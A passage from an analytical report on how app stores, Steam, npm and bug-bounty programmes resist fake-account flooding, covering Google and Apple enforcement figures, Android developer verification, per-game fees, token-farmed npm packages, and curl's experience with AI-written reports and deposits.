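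Google says the questions about the test help to keep out low-quality apps, malware and fraud. As a defence against a Sybil attack, however, the test is a form of vouching and has the weakness Douceur described, because an operator can supply the testers. Twelve accounts verified with US phone codes at 26 cents each would cost $3.12, and the same twelve could test the operator's next app, or an app from another of their developer accounts. Google might notice the overlap or the testers' inactivity, but faking some activity doesn't cost much either.

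Honest developers who don't have a dozen willing friends have a harder time. Some use exchanges such as AppSwap, where a developer gains one tester by testing someone else's app. AppSwap's *Google Play Closed Testing Requirements* advertises that people can typically find all 12 testers within a few days. This satisfies the rule, but the testers are other developers who need testers, so they don't provide the kind of feedback Google intended.

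The delay probably hurts a flooder more than the recruiting does. If an account survives ten weeks and spends the first three waiting, it loses three tenths of its income. But company accounts don't have to run the test, so an operator can avoid the delay by registering a company. Personal accounts created before the rule are also exempt, which makes them more valuable on the account market, much like established accounts at a stock-image agency.

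### Why did Google's bans fall?

The following totals come from Google's yearly safety reviews. The 2022 figures are from *How we fought bad apps and bad actors* (2023), and the 2024 figures are from Google (2025).

| Year | Developer accounts banned | Rule-breaking apps blocked | Apps blocked per ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 173,000 | 1.43 million | 8 |
| 2023 | 333,000 | 2.28 million | 7 |
| 2024 | 158,000 | 2.36 million | 15 |
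| 2025 | 80,000 | 1.75 million | 22 |

In its review of 2025, Google says that developer verification, mandatory pre-review checks and the testing rule have "raised the bar" and left bad actors with far fewer ways in. The timing partly fits this claim, since the testing rule applies to accounts created after 13 November 2023, and bans halved in 2024 and again in 2025.

The size of the drop depends on the starting year, though. The 2024 ban total was only 9% below the 2022 total, so 2023 may have been unusual. Google was already crediting identity checks with reducing the number of abusive accounts in 2022, but its bans nearly doubled in 2023, which it attributed to identifying fraud rings more effectively. A rise and a fall can both be good news, but if either counts as success, we can't use the ban total to judge which rules worked.

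Google's description of the banned accounts changed as well. The 2023 total covers accounts banned for "violations like confirmed malware and repeated severe policy violations", while the 2024 and 2025 totals cover accounts that "attempted to publish harmful apps", which may be a narrower group. In 2023 Google also changed how it counts rule-breaking apps to match EU reporting rules, so the first two figures in that column aren't strictly comparable.

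A simple model shows how little we can learn from the ban total. Let A be the number of bad accounts that people try to open in a year, e the share that the store refuses at sign-up, and d the share of the rest that it catches later. The store then bans A(1 − e)d accounts and misses A(1 − e)(1 − d). The ban totals in the table below are real, and the other numbers are invented to fit them.

| Scenario | Attempts | Refused at sign-up | Opened | Banned | Missed |
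|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 500,000 | 100,000 | 400,000 | 333,000 | 67,000 |
| 2025, fewer attackers | 120,000 | 24,000 | 96,000 | 80,000 | 16,000 |
| 2025, better entry checks | 500,000 | 400,000 | 100,000 | 80,000 | 20,000 |
| 2025, weaker detection | 500,000 | 100,000 | 400,000 | 80,000 | 320,000 |

The last scenario would badly harm users, yet it would produce the same ban total as the other two. A rule change could also produce that total, for example if Google had started removing only the app in cases where it used to close the whole account.

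Google could settle most of this with data it already holds or could easily collect. The number of refused applications would show whether there were fewer attackers or better entry checks, but Google's reviews for 2023 to 2025 don't give it. To estimate how much it misses, Google could have reviewers judge a random sample of live apps every year by the same standard. To show the effect of a rule change, it could publish one year's bans under both the old and new definitions. Monthly totals would also help, since a new definition should cause a sudden drop when it takes effect.

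Outsiders could track the price of verified developer accounts, as the Cambridge researchers do for phone codes. The price should rise if entry checks improve and fall if attackers lose interest.

The number of blocked apps is weak evidence. It fell by 23% between 2023 and 2025, while bans fell by 76%. If banned accounts had been submitting most of the blocked apps, and each had kept submitting about the same number, both figures should have fallen by a similar percentage. Each bad account may now submit more apps, which AI would make easy, or most blocked apps may come from ordinary developers who broke a rule and fixed it. Google's pre-review checks now warn developers about faults such as a broken link to a privacy policy, so part of the fall in blocked apps may be unrelated to attackers.

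### Apple's terminations and appeals

The number of developer accounts Apple terminates for fraud has risen since 2023, after a sharp fall that year. Pixel Envy's *Apple Gets Its Annual Fraud Prevention Headlines* (2025) collects figures from Apple's announcements, which report 428,000 terminations in 2022, 118,000 in 2023 and 146,000 in 2024. The total rose again in 2025, to 193,035. Apple attributed the 2023 fall to stopping more fraudulent accounts at the outset. The blog post raises the question of whether the 2024 rise then means weaker controls or more attempts at fraud, and whether anyone outside Apple can know.

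Apple reports that it rejected 139,000 developer enrolments in 2024 (Apple, 2025) and just over 138,000 in 2025. Rejections stayed flat while account terminations rose by about a third. This could mean that more bad accounts got past the entry checks, or that Apple became better at finding those already enrolled.

Google's bans halved in the same year. The two stores face the same AI tools and probably many of the same fraudsters, so the number of attackers can't easily explain both trends. Differences in what each company checks, and when, must explain much of them.

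Apple terminated 192,702 developer accounts for fraud in 2025 and 333 for breaking export controls. It lists no terminations for spam or for publishing too much, so it seems to handle ordinary flooding by rejecting the apps and to reserve account closures for dishonesty.

Apple is also unusually open about appeals:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer accounts terminated | 146,747 | 193,035 |
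| Appeals | 8,132 | 10,127 |
| Accounts restored | 225 | 499 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 2.8% | 4.9% |

The 2024 figures come from iClarified (2025). In 2025, about one termination in 390 ended in a restored account, which suggests that at least 0.25% of terminations were wrongful. The real rate could be much higher, because about 95% of developers who lost an account didn't appeal, and Apple decided the appeals of the rest. If Apple had closed 1% of those accounts by mistake, about 1,930 honest developers would have lost their accounts, and roughly three in four would still be without them.

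Apple says it rejects most appeals because most of the accounts were fraudulent. That may well be true, but Apple is assuming that its original decisions were right, which is what an appeal is supposed to check. An independent review of a few hundred rejected appeals would be far more informative. The rise in the success rate of appeals is also hard to interpret, since Apple may have made more mistakes or become more willing to admit them.

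Developers in the European Union have a separate complaints procedure for restricted apps and closed accounts. They filed 48 complaints in the year to July 2025, and Apple took about four days on average to handle each, according to Apple's *App Store annual report on P2B internal complaint-handling system*. That is far fewer than the 10,127 appeals worldwide, so perhaps few developers know that the procedure exists.

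### Twice as many apps, hardly more downloads

Yearly releases of new apps on Apple's store fell by 48% between 2016 and 2024, then rose by 30% in 2025 to nearly 600,000, according to data from the research firm Sensor Tower cited in *The Vibe Coding Effect?* (Tilley, 2026). In the first quarter of 2026, developers released 235,800 new apps, 84% more than a year earlier.

The growth has continued. The total for 2026 reached almost 560,000 by the end of June, according to TechSpot (2026), which implies about 324,000 in the second quarter.

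Tilley and others attribute the surge to vibe coding, in which a person describes an app and an AI model writes the code. Appfigures, another firm that tracks app stores, put the rise in first-quarter releases at 60%. MacStories' *Coding Agents Are Reshaping the App Store* (2026) dates the start of the surge to late 2025, around when Anthropic released its Claude Opus 4.5 model. Utilities moved up Appfigures' category ranking, and productivity apps entered the top five. These are the sorts of small tools that one person might build to solve their own problem.

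Sensor Tower's percentages imply that developers released roughly 890,000 apps in 2016, when they had to write the code themselves. The 2025 total was well below that, but the 2026 total will pass the 2016 total if the pace holds.

Downloads rose by only 2% in the first half of 2026 while the number of new apps doubled, according to the same firm's data (Mendes, 2026, *App Store added nearly as many new apps in H1 2026*). Apple counted about 930 million downloads a week in 2025, so even a 2% rise would add about 19 million a week. Some of the new apps may also have taken downloads from older ones. But if most of the extra apps had met a need that existing apps did not, downloads should have grown faster.

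### New developers or the same operators?

Apple's figures suggest that a large part of the App Store's growth in 2025 came from real newcomers. The company says 306,000 new developers joined that year. If each released at least one app, they account for half or more of the year's 600,000 new apps. The number of registered developers also grew by 17%, to 60.6 million, but far fewer developers publish apps than register, since the store holds only 2.2 million apps.

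Some of those 306,000 could be the same operator under several names, and account terminations give a rough check on this. Suppose operators with many accounts supplied a tenth of new apps in 2024 and all of the growth in 2025. Their output would have quadrupled, from 10 apps in every 100 to 40 in 130. If they had kept the same number of apps per account and Apple had caught the same share of those accounts, terminations should have roughly quadrupled too. Terminations actually rose by 32%, about as fast as new apps.

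This argument has two weak points. The operators may have put more apps on each account, which would make sense when an account costs $99 a year and AI writes the apps. Apple may also have caught a smaller share of their accounts. Both are plausible, so the comparison makes it unlikely that Sybil attacks produced most of the growth in 2025 but does not rule it out. Apple has not yet published termination figures for 2026, when the growth was much faster.

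Rejections also suggest that a few large operators were not swamping the store with junk. In 2025 Apple rejected 371,000 submissions as spam, copies of other apps or otherwise misleading, about 4% of everything it reviewed. The share should have been higher if these operators had been swamping the store and reviewers had recognised the junk. But a reviewer who sees one to-do list app at a time may not realise that the same person submitted forty others under different names. Apple says it uses AI to analyse how similar apps are, which should help with this.

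Apple could answer the question by publishing how many new apps come from accounts in their first year and how many accounts share a bank account or a device. Sensor Tower could partly answer it by counting apps per developer name.

### Newcomers wait longer for review

The new apps have slowed Apple's reviews, at least for some developers. In Mobilegamer.biz's *App Store review times are being dragged down* (2026), several small and mid-sized game studios say approvals that used to take a day or two now sometimes take weeks. One had five apps waiting for more than a week that Google Play had approved within 24 hours. Another complained that reviewers had flagged its games as spam or copies because of common features such as the style of play.

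Apple said it had averaged 378,000 submissions a week over the previous 12 weeks, more than twice the 2025 average of 175,000, and that reviews took 1.5 days on average. According to Burkhardt (2026), in *Apple needs a better solution for the App Store's vibe coding flood*, Apple said in June that developers were submitting more than 1,000 apps an hour, which is roughly the 2025 average.

The studios and Apple could both be right. If 5% of submissions took three weeks and the rest took about half a day, the average would still be 1.5 days. The studios are few and anonymous, so it isn't clear how common the long waits are.

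Apple also says it gives priority to updates of existing apps and has added safeguards against developers who keep resubmitting an app without fixing it. One studio with a five-year-old game had noticed no delay in reviews of its updates. In effect, Apple has introduced a mild form of earned quota. Developers with an app already on the store get quick reviews, while newcomers wait in a slower queue where junk delays the honest ones, as at Adobe Stock.

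The studios said that Google Play had not slowed down. Its testing rule may be one reason, since an app from a new personal account can't reach the final review until 12 people have kept it for two weeks. Google may also rely more on automated review, or may simply have received fewer new apps. The studios' experience doesn't show which of these explanations is right.

### Identity checks outside the store

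Google has extended identity verification to Android apps distributed outside Google Play. Android users have always been able to install apps from other stores or directly from websites, which is known as sideloading. A developer banned from Google Play could therefore keep releasing apps through those channels under any name.

Android developer verification requires developers to prove their identity to Google, register each app and show that they hold its signing key, a secret code that lets a phone confirm that an update comes from whoever made the original app. Anyone can create a signing key for free, which made it a cheap pseudonym of the kind Friedman and Resnick studied. Verification ties the key to a real identity, which costs money to replace. Someone running fake accounts can still rent another person's identity, but has to rent a new one after each ban.

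The requirement took effect on 30 September 2026 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand. Google's *Android developer verification* (2026) lists seven participating stores: Google Play and those of Samsung, Xiaomi, Oppo, Vivo, Honor and Transsion. The requirement applies to certified devices, meaning those that ship with Google's services. F-Droid, a store for open-source apps, says these make up over 95% of Android devices outside China, according to The Hacker News' *Google Sets Sept. 30 Deadline for Android Developer Verification in Four Countries* (2026).

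In January 2027 Google will begin extending the rule to every country, starting with the same seven stores. Over the following months the rule will cover all other sources, including open-source stores and websites, according to *Android developer verification will reach every install source* (Pogorelec, 2026).

Google mainly argues that anonymity lets people who distribute harmful apps keep coming back. Its scanner found more than 27 million new malicious apps from outside Google Play in 2025, up from 13 million in 2024. Google also studied the main malware families that abuse phone permissions in ways linked to financial fraud, and found that over 95% of their installations came from browsers, messaging apps and file managers.

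These figures show a problem outside the stores, but they are weaker evidence that verification would fix it. Google says it has seen how effective verification is on Google Play, but the most obvious public evidence for that is the falling number of bans, which is ambiguous. The first phase won't add much evidence, because it covers only apps from participating stores, and by June over 99% of apps from Google Play developers were already registered. Applying the rule to sideloaded apps will be a better test. If Google does that in some countries before others, it could compare their malware rates.

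### The dispute over Android verification

Keep Android Open, a campaign against the requirement, objects that developers will have to pay Google a fee, accept its terms, hand over government identification and list all their apps, even if they never use its store. Developers could no longer give friends an app they wrote without going through Google. The campaign also argues that people bought Android phones on the promise that they could run any software they chose.

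Google has kept two ways to install unregistered apps, so the campaign Keep Android Open exaggerates when it warns of a worldwide block with "no opt-out" on its home page, *Your phone is about to stop being yours*. People with a computer can use a developer tool called Android Debug Bridge. Everyone else can use what Google calls the advanced flow, which Simons (2026) describes in *Android’s controversial sideloading rules go global in January*. The user turns on an option in the phone's developer settings, confirms that nobody is pressuring them, restarts the phone and waits 24 hours. The phone then accepts unregistered apps for a week or indefinitely.

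Scammers who talk victims through an installation over the phone rely on urgency, and the one-day wait is meant to give victims time to ask somebody. But it also puts off people who only want to try a friend's app. *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here* (Keverenge, 2026) reports an Android Authority poll in which 82% of respondents said that the approach was overkill or made Android less open. The respondents were readers of a site for Android enthusiasts, who are much more likely than most people to sideload apps and much less likely to fall for a scam.

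F-Droid has been one of the rule's strongest critics, and Keep Android Open quotes it calling the rule an "existential threat". F-Droid builds many of its apps from public source code and signs them with its own key, so it's unclear who should register them. The volunteers who wrote an app may have lost interest or may not want to give Google their passports. If F-Droid registered the app itself, it would be claiming other people's work. *F-Droid's biggest update in a decade is coming despite Google's sideloading crackdown* (Mehta, 2026) reports that the team has nonetheless rewritten its app completely.

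According to Google, registered apps make up over 99% of Android installs, so most users will notice nothing. But the rule could still affect many developers, because a few very popular apps account for a large share of installs and the remaining 1% could include thousands of small apps.

Google has made concessions to small developers. Since August, students and hobbyists have been able to open a limited distribution account, which requires no fee or government identification. Google raised the device limit for these accounts from 20 to 50. It has also published a guide to registering apps from open-source stores, and tools for registering many apps at once.

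The 50-device limit is a sensible way to let unverified developers in because it caps how many people each account can reach, rather than how much it can upload. To reach 10,000 phones, a malware operator would need 200 such accounts and would have to get each phone authorised. If a 26-cent phone code were the only obstacle to opening an account, all 200 would cost $52, so the limit's effectiveness depends heavily on how well Google spots accounts run by the same operator.

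The limited account removes most of the burden for someone who writes an app for a school class or a few relatives. It doesn't help the anonymous author of a free app with 5,000 users on F-Droid, who will have to register with Google or ask each new user to go through the 24-hour wait.

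## Deposits and token stakes: Steam, npm and bug bounties

Google and Apple charge developers for an account, while Steam, the largest store for PC games, charges $100 for each game. As with Etsy's listing fee, an operator can't avoid Steam's fee by opening more accounts, so the marketplace doesn't need to know which accounts belong to the same person.

Honest sellers also pay a charge like this, so many marketplaces refund those who behave. Someone then has to decide who behaved, and that decision depends on what the seller has at stake.

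| What the seller risks | Example | Who decides that the seller loses it |
|---|---|---|
| A cash deposit on each item | Steam's fee, deposits for bug reports | Buyers at Steam, reviewers at a bug bounty |
| Accumulated standing | A reporter's score on a bug-bounty site | The project that received the report |
| Tokens that others can confiscate | Reviewers of software packages in the tea protocol | Other participants in the protocol |

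If the decision depends on reading the item, the marketplace is back to judging content, and its mistakes now cost people money.

### A hundred dollars a game

Until 2017, most small developers had to win votes from Steam's users to get a game listed, under a scheme called Greenlight. They paid $100 once, however many games they submitted, according to Destructoid's *Valve’s publishing fee for Steam Direct is $100 per game*. In 2017 Valve, which runs Steam, replaced the vote with tax paperwork, an identity check and a fee for each game. Valve aimed to "decrease the noise in the submission pipeline", according to Game Developer. PC Gamer reported that Valve had considered fees of up to $5,000 before settling on $100.

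Under the current terms, Steam refunds the $100 once a game has made $1,000 in adjusted gross revenue from the store and in-app purchases. Valve doesn't have to judge the game's quality, because the refund depends on whether people buy it. Faking the sales would lose money because Valve normally keeps 30% of revenue. An operator who bought $1,000 worth of their own game would lose about $300 to recover $100.

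The drawback is that sales don't measure honesty, so an honest student who gives away a small game with no in-app purchases never gets the $100 back.

### Did Steam's fee deter anyone?

Trackers counted between 4,000 and 5,000 new games in 2016, the last full year of Greenlight, and about twice as many in 2018. But Valve abolished the vote when it introduced the new fee, and the vote may well have kept out more games than the fee did.

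Releases on Steam kept growing. PC Gamer's *With over 13,000 new games on Steam this year so far* (2025) gives 13,179 for 2023 and about 18,000 for 2024. For 2025, How To Market A Game lists counts from four trackers, ranging from 20,008 to 20,558. That is roughly a tenth more than in 2024, while new apps on Apple's store rose by 30%. Steam's fee for each game could explain some of the difference, but a PC game may also be harder to make with AI than a to-do list app.

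Many developers never earn back the fee. The research firm Gamalytic counted nearly 13,000 releases by October 2025 and estimated that over 5,000 of them had made less than $100, according to GamesRadar's *Over 5,000 games released on Steam this year didn't make enough money* (2025). Valve returns the fee once a game makes $1,000, and 65.9% of the games had made less than that, according to Tech4Gamers' *2025 Steam Data Shows 40% of Games Failed to Make Even $100* (2025). Some of these games had been on sale for only a few days, so the final shares should be lower. Still, 80 Level's *Steam Earned $16B+ in 2025* reports that about 9,300 of the year's roughly 19,000 releases had fewer than ten user reviews, and 2,200 of those had none.

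Most of these 5,000 games probably came from hobbyists who wanted a game on Steam or optimists who expected theirs to sell, rather than from flooders. Someone mass-producing junk games for the revenue would lose money on every game that made less than $100, and would soon stop. A fee works best on people who calculate their returns, and flooders are more likely to do that than first-time developers.

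A $100 fee is a very strong defence against that kind of operator, because it is a thousand times the ten cents that each junk item earned in the earlier model. But anyone the fee deterred submitted nothing, so the release counts don't measure how many people it kept out. A much higher fee would have badly hurt honest developers. At $1,000, about two thirds of the 2025 releases in Gamalytic's data would have earned less than the fee.

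Many games still find buyers. Valve says a record 5,863 games earned more than $100,000 in 2025 (gamedevreports, *Valve*). Most must be older games, since Gamalytic's October data showed only about 1,000 of that year's releases above that level.

### Tokens for software packages

npm is a public store of JavaScript packages, pieces of code that programmers reuse. Each package lists its dependencies, the other packages it needs in order to work. Publishing costs nothing and so does downloading, so flooding npm made little commercial sense until someone outside it offered to pay.

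The tea protocol was meant to reward the volunteers who maintain useful packages. *A Decentralized Protocol for Open-Source Developers to Capture the Value They Create*, by Howell, Borrel and colleagues, proposed paying maintainers according to their contributions through a registry on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly. Tea announced on Business Wire in 2022 that developers would build their reputations by submitting packages, checking them and locking up tokens to support them.

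Under the protocol, experienced developers called "tea tasters" would also check a package's stated function and stake their own reputation and money on the verdict, according to Open Source For You's *Tea Releases New Protocol for Rewarding Open Source Developers*. A taster could lose that money only if another expert read the package and showed that the verdict was wrong. A community might manage such reviews for a few hundred disputed packages a year.

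Collecting rewards took much less effort. *Exploring the Susceptibility to Fraud of Monetary Incentive Mechanisms* (Swierzy, Pohl and colleagues, 2025) describes the process in tea's test version, which launched in early 2024. A maintainer put a file called tea.yaml in a repository on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The package's entry on npm had to point to that repository, but the repository did not have to contain the package's code. Tea then allocated tokens using a score called teaRank, which estimated a package's importance from the packages that depended on it.

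In the earlier model's terms, c, g and h were all close to zero for someone who registered empty packages. Unlike the tasters, the people collecting the rewards had nothing to lose.

### Why the score attracted empty packages

TeaRank is based on PageRank, the algorithm Google originally used to rank web pages. In the standard version, every package gets the same small baseline score and passes 85% of its score to its dependencies. A package ranks highly when many others depend on it, especially if those packages also rank highly.

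Suppose an operator publishes 1,000 empty packages that all depend on one target package, which depends on all of them in return. The target then scores about 460 times the average. Tea adjusted the algorithm and didn't publish its code, so the real gain may have been different, but the incentive was the same because each new package brought its own baseline score, which the operator could direct to any package.

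The security firm Sonatype reported about 15,000 such packages in April 2024. Swierzy and colleagues later identified 71,710, including 532 of the 1,000 npm packages with the most dependants, which made dependency counts an unreliable way to find the most important packages on npm. Tea's tokens had no cash value at the time, so the operators were working in the hope of being paid later.

AWS's *Amazon Inspector detects over 150,000 malicious packages linked to token farming campaign* reported packages found in a search between 24 October and 12 November 2025. The packages contained little or no original code and often depended on one another in circles. They filled up the registry and made real software harder to find, but they didn't steal passwords or damage computers.

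An earlier count found about 80,000 packages from 18 accounts, according to SecurityWeek's *Amazon Detects 150,000 NPM Packages in Worm-Powered Campaign*. That is more than 4,400 packages per account. Unlike the growth in books or apps, this was clearly the work of a few operators, who needed few fake accounts because one account could publish thousands of packages. With a cap of two new packages per account per week, publishing 80,000 in a year would have taken about 770 accounts. Companies that release dozens of related packages together would have needed exceptions.

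Content detection worked unusually well here because publishers could get paid only if their packages contained or pointed to a tea.yaml file, which named the wallet to pay. AWS reported the packages to the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, which took an average of 30 minutes to assign each one an identifier that other companies could use to block it. But tea had offered the rewards while npm and its users dealt with the junk, so npm couldn't stop the flood by withholding payment.

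### Which reputation scores resist fake identities?

Cheng and Friedman's *Sybilproof Reputation Mechanisms* (2005) explains why adjusting a score like teaRank can't fully protect it from fake accounts. The paper models a community as a network in which each link shows how much one participant trusts another. A score is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of links and gives nobody a special position. The paper proves that no useful symmetric score can resist a Sybil attack.

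An attacker can copy the entire network with fake identities. The fake copy of the most trusted participant then has exactly the same pattern of links around it as the original, so a symmetric score must rate the two equally.

Scores can resist the attack if they measure trust from a chosen starting point. One such score is maximum flow, which treats each link as a pipe whose width is the amount of trust. A participant's score is the most that could flow to them from the starting point. If the pipes from honest participants to an attacker's group have a total width of 2, no identity in the group can score more than 2, however many the attacker creates.

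Under maximum flow, an attacker who stands between the starting point and other participants can still cheat by cutting them off, which lowers their scores and moves the attacker up the ranking. Cheng and Friedman show that scoring each participant by only the single strongest path also prevents this, but it ignores all the other evidence in the participant's favour.

Neither score would have made tea safe, though, because tea paid for each package. An attacker with 1,000 packages behind pipes of total width 2 could get a score of 2 for each package and collect payment for a total score of 2,000. Scores that stop any one identity from gaining are enough for choosing whom to trust, but a scheme that hands out money also has to limit what a group of identities can collect in total.

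Swierzy and colleagues suggest using known, reliable packages as trust anchors. If only those packages received PageRank's baseline score, a cluster of empty packages that no genuine packages depended on would score zero. If some did depend on it, the cluster's total score could be at most about 6.7 times the score they passed to it, whether it had ten members or 100,000.

Someone would have to choose the anchors, which is awkward for a protocol designed to do without a central authority. Swierzy and colleagues contrast tea with Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund, which had €17 million for open-source software in 2024 and whose staff and outside experts assess each application for up to six months. Swierzy and colleagues found the fund highly resistant to fraud, but nobody could review 150,000 packages that way. According to a 2026 filing published by Blockworks, tea still calculates teaRank from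 dependencies. The filing also describes features for project identity and for checking how packages are built.

### What happened when curl stopped paying

A bug bounty pays outsiders for reporting security flaws. These reports are also content, and an expert has to read each one. curl is a free program and code library for transferring data. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, estimates in *The pressure* that it has perhaps 30 billion installations. curl's bounty began in 2019 and paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, or about $1,150 each.

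Stenberg (2025) complained in *Death by a thousand slops* that about 5% of that year's reports had turned out to be real vulnerabilities by July, down from more than 15% in earlier years. About a fifth of the reports were obviously AI-written nonsense, and a person could have written some of the other bad ones. Each report occupied three or four members of the security team, usually for at least half an hour. At half an hour per person, finding one real vulnerability took about 35 hours of volunteer and staff time, compared with 12 hours when 15% of reports were real.

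Reputation penalties didn't help. HackerOne, the website that handled the reports, lowers a reporter's reputation when a project closes a report as not applicable. That worries experienced users, but Stenberg pointed out that a newcomer can create another account the next week.

curl stopped paying at the end of January 2026 and moved its reports to GitHub. The flow dropped substantially in February. GitHub's reporting system lacked features the team wanted, such as private comments and a way to publish invalid reports, so curl returned to HackerOne in March, still without rewards.

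| Period | Reports received | Share confirmed | Cash reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | Under half the 2025 rate | Over 15% | Yes |
| First half of 2025 | About 2 a week | About 5% | Yes |
| April 2026 | About twice the 2025 rate | 15–16% | No |
| May 2026 | More than 1 a day | Not given | No |
| July 2026 | None accepted | – | No |
| One week in October 2026 | About 10 a day | Not given | No |

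Stenberg (2026) reports in *High-Quality Chaos* that the confirmed rate recovered after curl dropped its bounty. Better AI models are a more likely explanation for the improvement in quality than the removal of the money. When someone asked online what curl had done to improve the reports, Stenberg, posting as bagder, answered "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". Maintainers of more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they had seen the same trend, and they hadn't all dropped a bounty that winter.

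The February drop is better evidence that money mattered, though the move to GitHub could also have caused it. According to HackerOne's figures, other open-source projects with paid bounties, such as Ruby and Rails, saw little or no increase in reports during 2025, so money can't be the only reason people sent curl so many reports.

By October the problem had changed. Junk reports had been practically gone since spring, according to *ignore the slop* (Stenberg, 2026), and all of the hundreds of reports from recent months involved AI to some extent. Most were accurate. Many described combinations of settings nobody would use in practice, but the curl project couldn't ignore them, because if it refuses to list a real vulnerability, someone else can have it listed.

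curl has responded by limiting the work instead of punishing the reporters. It accepted no vulnerability reports during July, and Stenberg (2026), in *What the bliss taught us*, called this possibly the project's best decision in a long while. Since 26 October, reporters have had to post less serious vulnerabilities publicly, so that more people can help assess and fix them. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, accepts that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit them. The project also cut the number of code changes a contributor may have awaiting review to two, whether or not they use AI, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*.

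### Deposits for bug reports

Several bounty programmes charge for each report. Organisations on Cantina, a bounty site, can require a deposit, and Cantina's *Deposits for Bounty Submissions* uses $10 and $100 as examples. Code4rena's *Bounties* lists a deposit of 25 USDC (digital tokens worth about a dollar each). The Ethereum Foundation's bounty submission form requires reporters to "burn" a little cryptocurrency, which destroys it so that nobody receives it.

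| Programme | Reporter gets the money back | Reporter loses it |
|---|---|---|
| Cantina | For valid reports and honest mistakes | For spam, low-effort or AI-generated reports, or exaggerated severity |
| Code4rena | For valid reports and real problems the project won't fix | For invalid reports or spam |
| Ethereum | Never | Always |

Cantina's rule is the most lenient toward honest reporters, but it is also the hardest to apply, because a reviewer has to decide whether a wrong report was an honest mistake or a careless one. The rule on AI-generated reports is also out of date if taken literally. It could have cost nearly every reporter in curl's recent reports their deposit, including those who found real vulnerabilities.

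Applying Code4rena's rule only requires deciding whether a report is valid. But even in curl's good years, about 85% of reports weren't confirmed vulnerabilities. If reporters lost $25 for each of those, they would pay about $142 per confirmed vulnerability. Some unconfirmed reports would qualify for a refund, so the cost would be somewhat lower, but the deposit would still work much like a fee for many honest reporters.

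Nobody gets a refund under Ethereum's burn, so no deposit can be wrongly confiscated. The burn also gives the Ethereum Foundation no financial reason to reject a report, whereas a company that keeps forfeited deposits would have one. A panel later judges whether to pay the reward. The foundation accepts anonymous reports but uses payout-linked KYC, requiring proof of identity before it pays anyone.

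Whether a deposit deters anyone depends on the reward. If a reporter wins B with probability p and otherwise loses the deposit D, sending a report is worthwhile when

pB > (1 − p)D.

GitHub (2026) now pays $250 for a minor flaw and $10,000 for a critical one in its bounty programme. At those rates, a reporter who had to put down a $25 deposit would need at least a 9% chance of success to profit from reporting a minor flaw, but only a one-in-400 chance for a critical one. A $250 deposit would raise the second figure to about one in 41. Unless the deposit rises with the severity that the reporter claims, it therefore discourages reports of minor flaws more than far-fetched reports of critical ones.

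At curl's average reward of $1,150 and the 5% success rate of 2025, a deposit just above $60 would have made the typical report unprofitable. Someone who was right 15% of the time would still have come out about $120 ahead per report, so on paper the deposit separates the two groups quite well. Stenberg rejected the idea because taking payments from many countries is a burden, refunds and disputed charges create work, and some people with real findings wouldn't pay.

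There is little evidence from actual deposits. Sherlock, a firm that runs bounties for blockchain projects, requires a $250 deposit per report. It said in a proposal that the deposit "filters out low-quality reports", but this was a sales pitch. A trial would have to compare similar programmes with and without deposits, and count the real vulnerabilities that went unreported as well as the junk reports avoided.

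A deposit also doesn't reduce the work that accurate reports create. If curl had charged a $60 deposit in October, it would have refunded the money for every confirmed vulnerability, and the maintainers would still have had to write the fixes.

GitHub asks for evidence instead. In explaining its stricter standards, it tells newcomers to include a working proof of concept, which demonstrates that the flaw exists. Stenberg says producing one used to be a really complicated part of a reporter's job and now takes a prompt or two. Proofs of concept no longer limit how many reports one person can send, but they still make reports easier to verify.

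### Vouching by trusted members

Another option, which requires no money from newcomers, is to have established members vouch for them. The preprint server arXiv has long asked some new authors to get an endorsement from someone who already publishes in the field.

Douceur's objection to vouching applies here, because an attacker who gets one fake member accepted can use it to introduce more. If every member could introduce three newcomers immediately after joining, one bad account could lead to 59,049 newcomers in the tenth round. The marketplace can slow this growth by making new members wait a year before introducing anyone, and by reducing members' own standing when someone they introduced misbehaves. A record of who introduced whom also lets the marketplace investigate a whole group once it finds one bad account.

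Making members responsible for newcomers has drawbacks. People will vouch for friends and colleagues and refuse strangers, including talented ones from countries or schools they don't know. Some will sell their introductions, as people already rent out their identities. Someone still has to decide what counts as misbehaviour before punishing the person who vouched.

Stenberg's wish list for a reporting system includes a milder version, with reputations based on how reporters behaved towards other projects, and limits on new accounts. *StarveSpam* (2025) tests a similar idea on blockchain traffic. Each computer that relays transactions tracks how its neighbours have behaved and slows down the bad ones. On recorded data from a major spam event, each computer could block over 95% of spam while dropping 3% of honest traffic, outperforming the fee-based defences in the comparison. Spammers who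 knew about the system might behave well at first, and bad books are probably harder to recognise than bad transactions.

### Who can afford the deposit?

Friedman and Resnick point out that an entry fee is a bigger burden for a poor person than a rich one. The same is true of a deposit, even when everyone honest gets the money back. A researcher with twenty reports awaiting a decision would have $500 locked up at Code4rena. In poorer countries, the $100 that Steam requires for each game can be more than a week's pay. Code4rena's deposit also requires a cryptocurrency wallet with enough extra currency to cover the transaction fee, which many first-time reporters don't have.

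Academic conferences are trying similar charges. IJCAI, a large AI conference, adopted a submission fee for 2026, and *Academic Conferences are Potentially Facing Denominator Gaming* (2026) warns that even a nominal fee can exclude researchers with little funding. *Want Better ML Reviews?* (2026) proposes a refundable deposit of about ten points, which researchers would earn by reviewing other papers. Authors would lose the points only if all the reviewers rated the paper poorly. Reviewers disagree about borderline papers but are much more consistent about very weak ones, so this rule minimizes wrongful confiscation. The deposit also requires work instead of money, though newcomers start with no points.

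*Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap* (Lawford, 2026) compares fees with quotas that let through the same expected number of papers. A quota makes all authors choose their own best work, while a fee affects authors differently and can price some out entirely when everyone has plenty of manuscripts to submit. But a quota gives an author with five excellent papers no more room than an author with none. Lawford derives the condition under which the average paper is at least as good with the quota as with the fee.

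However, the quota works only if the marketplace can tell people apart, while Steam's fee works even if it can't. A bounty programme would have the same problem if it waived the deposit on a newcomer's first report. Someone running fake accounts could send every report from a new account, paying 26 cents for a US phone code each time instead of the $25 deposit.

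## Music streaming: withholding royalties from fake listening

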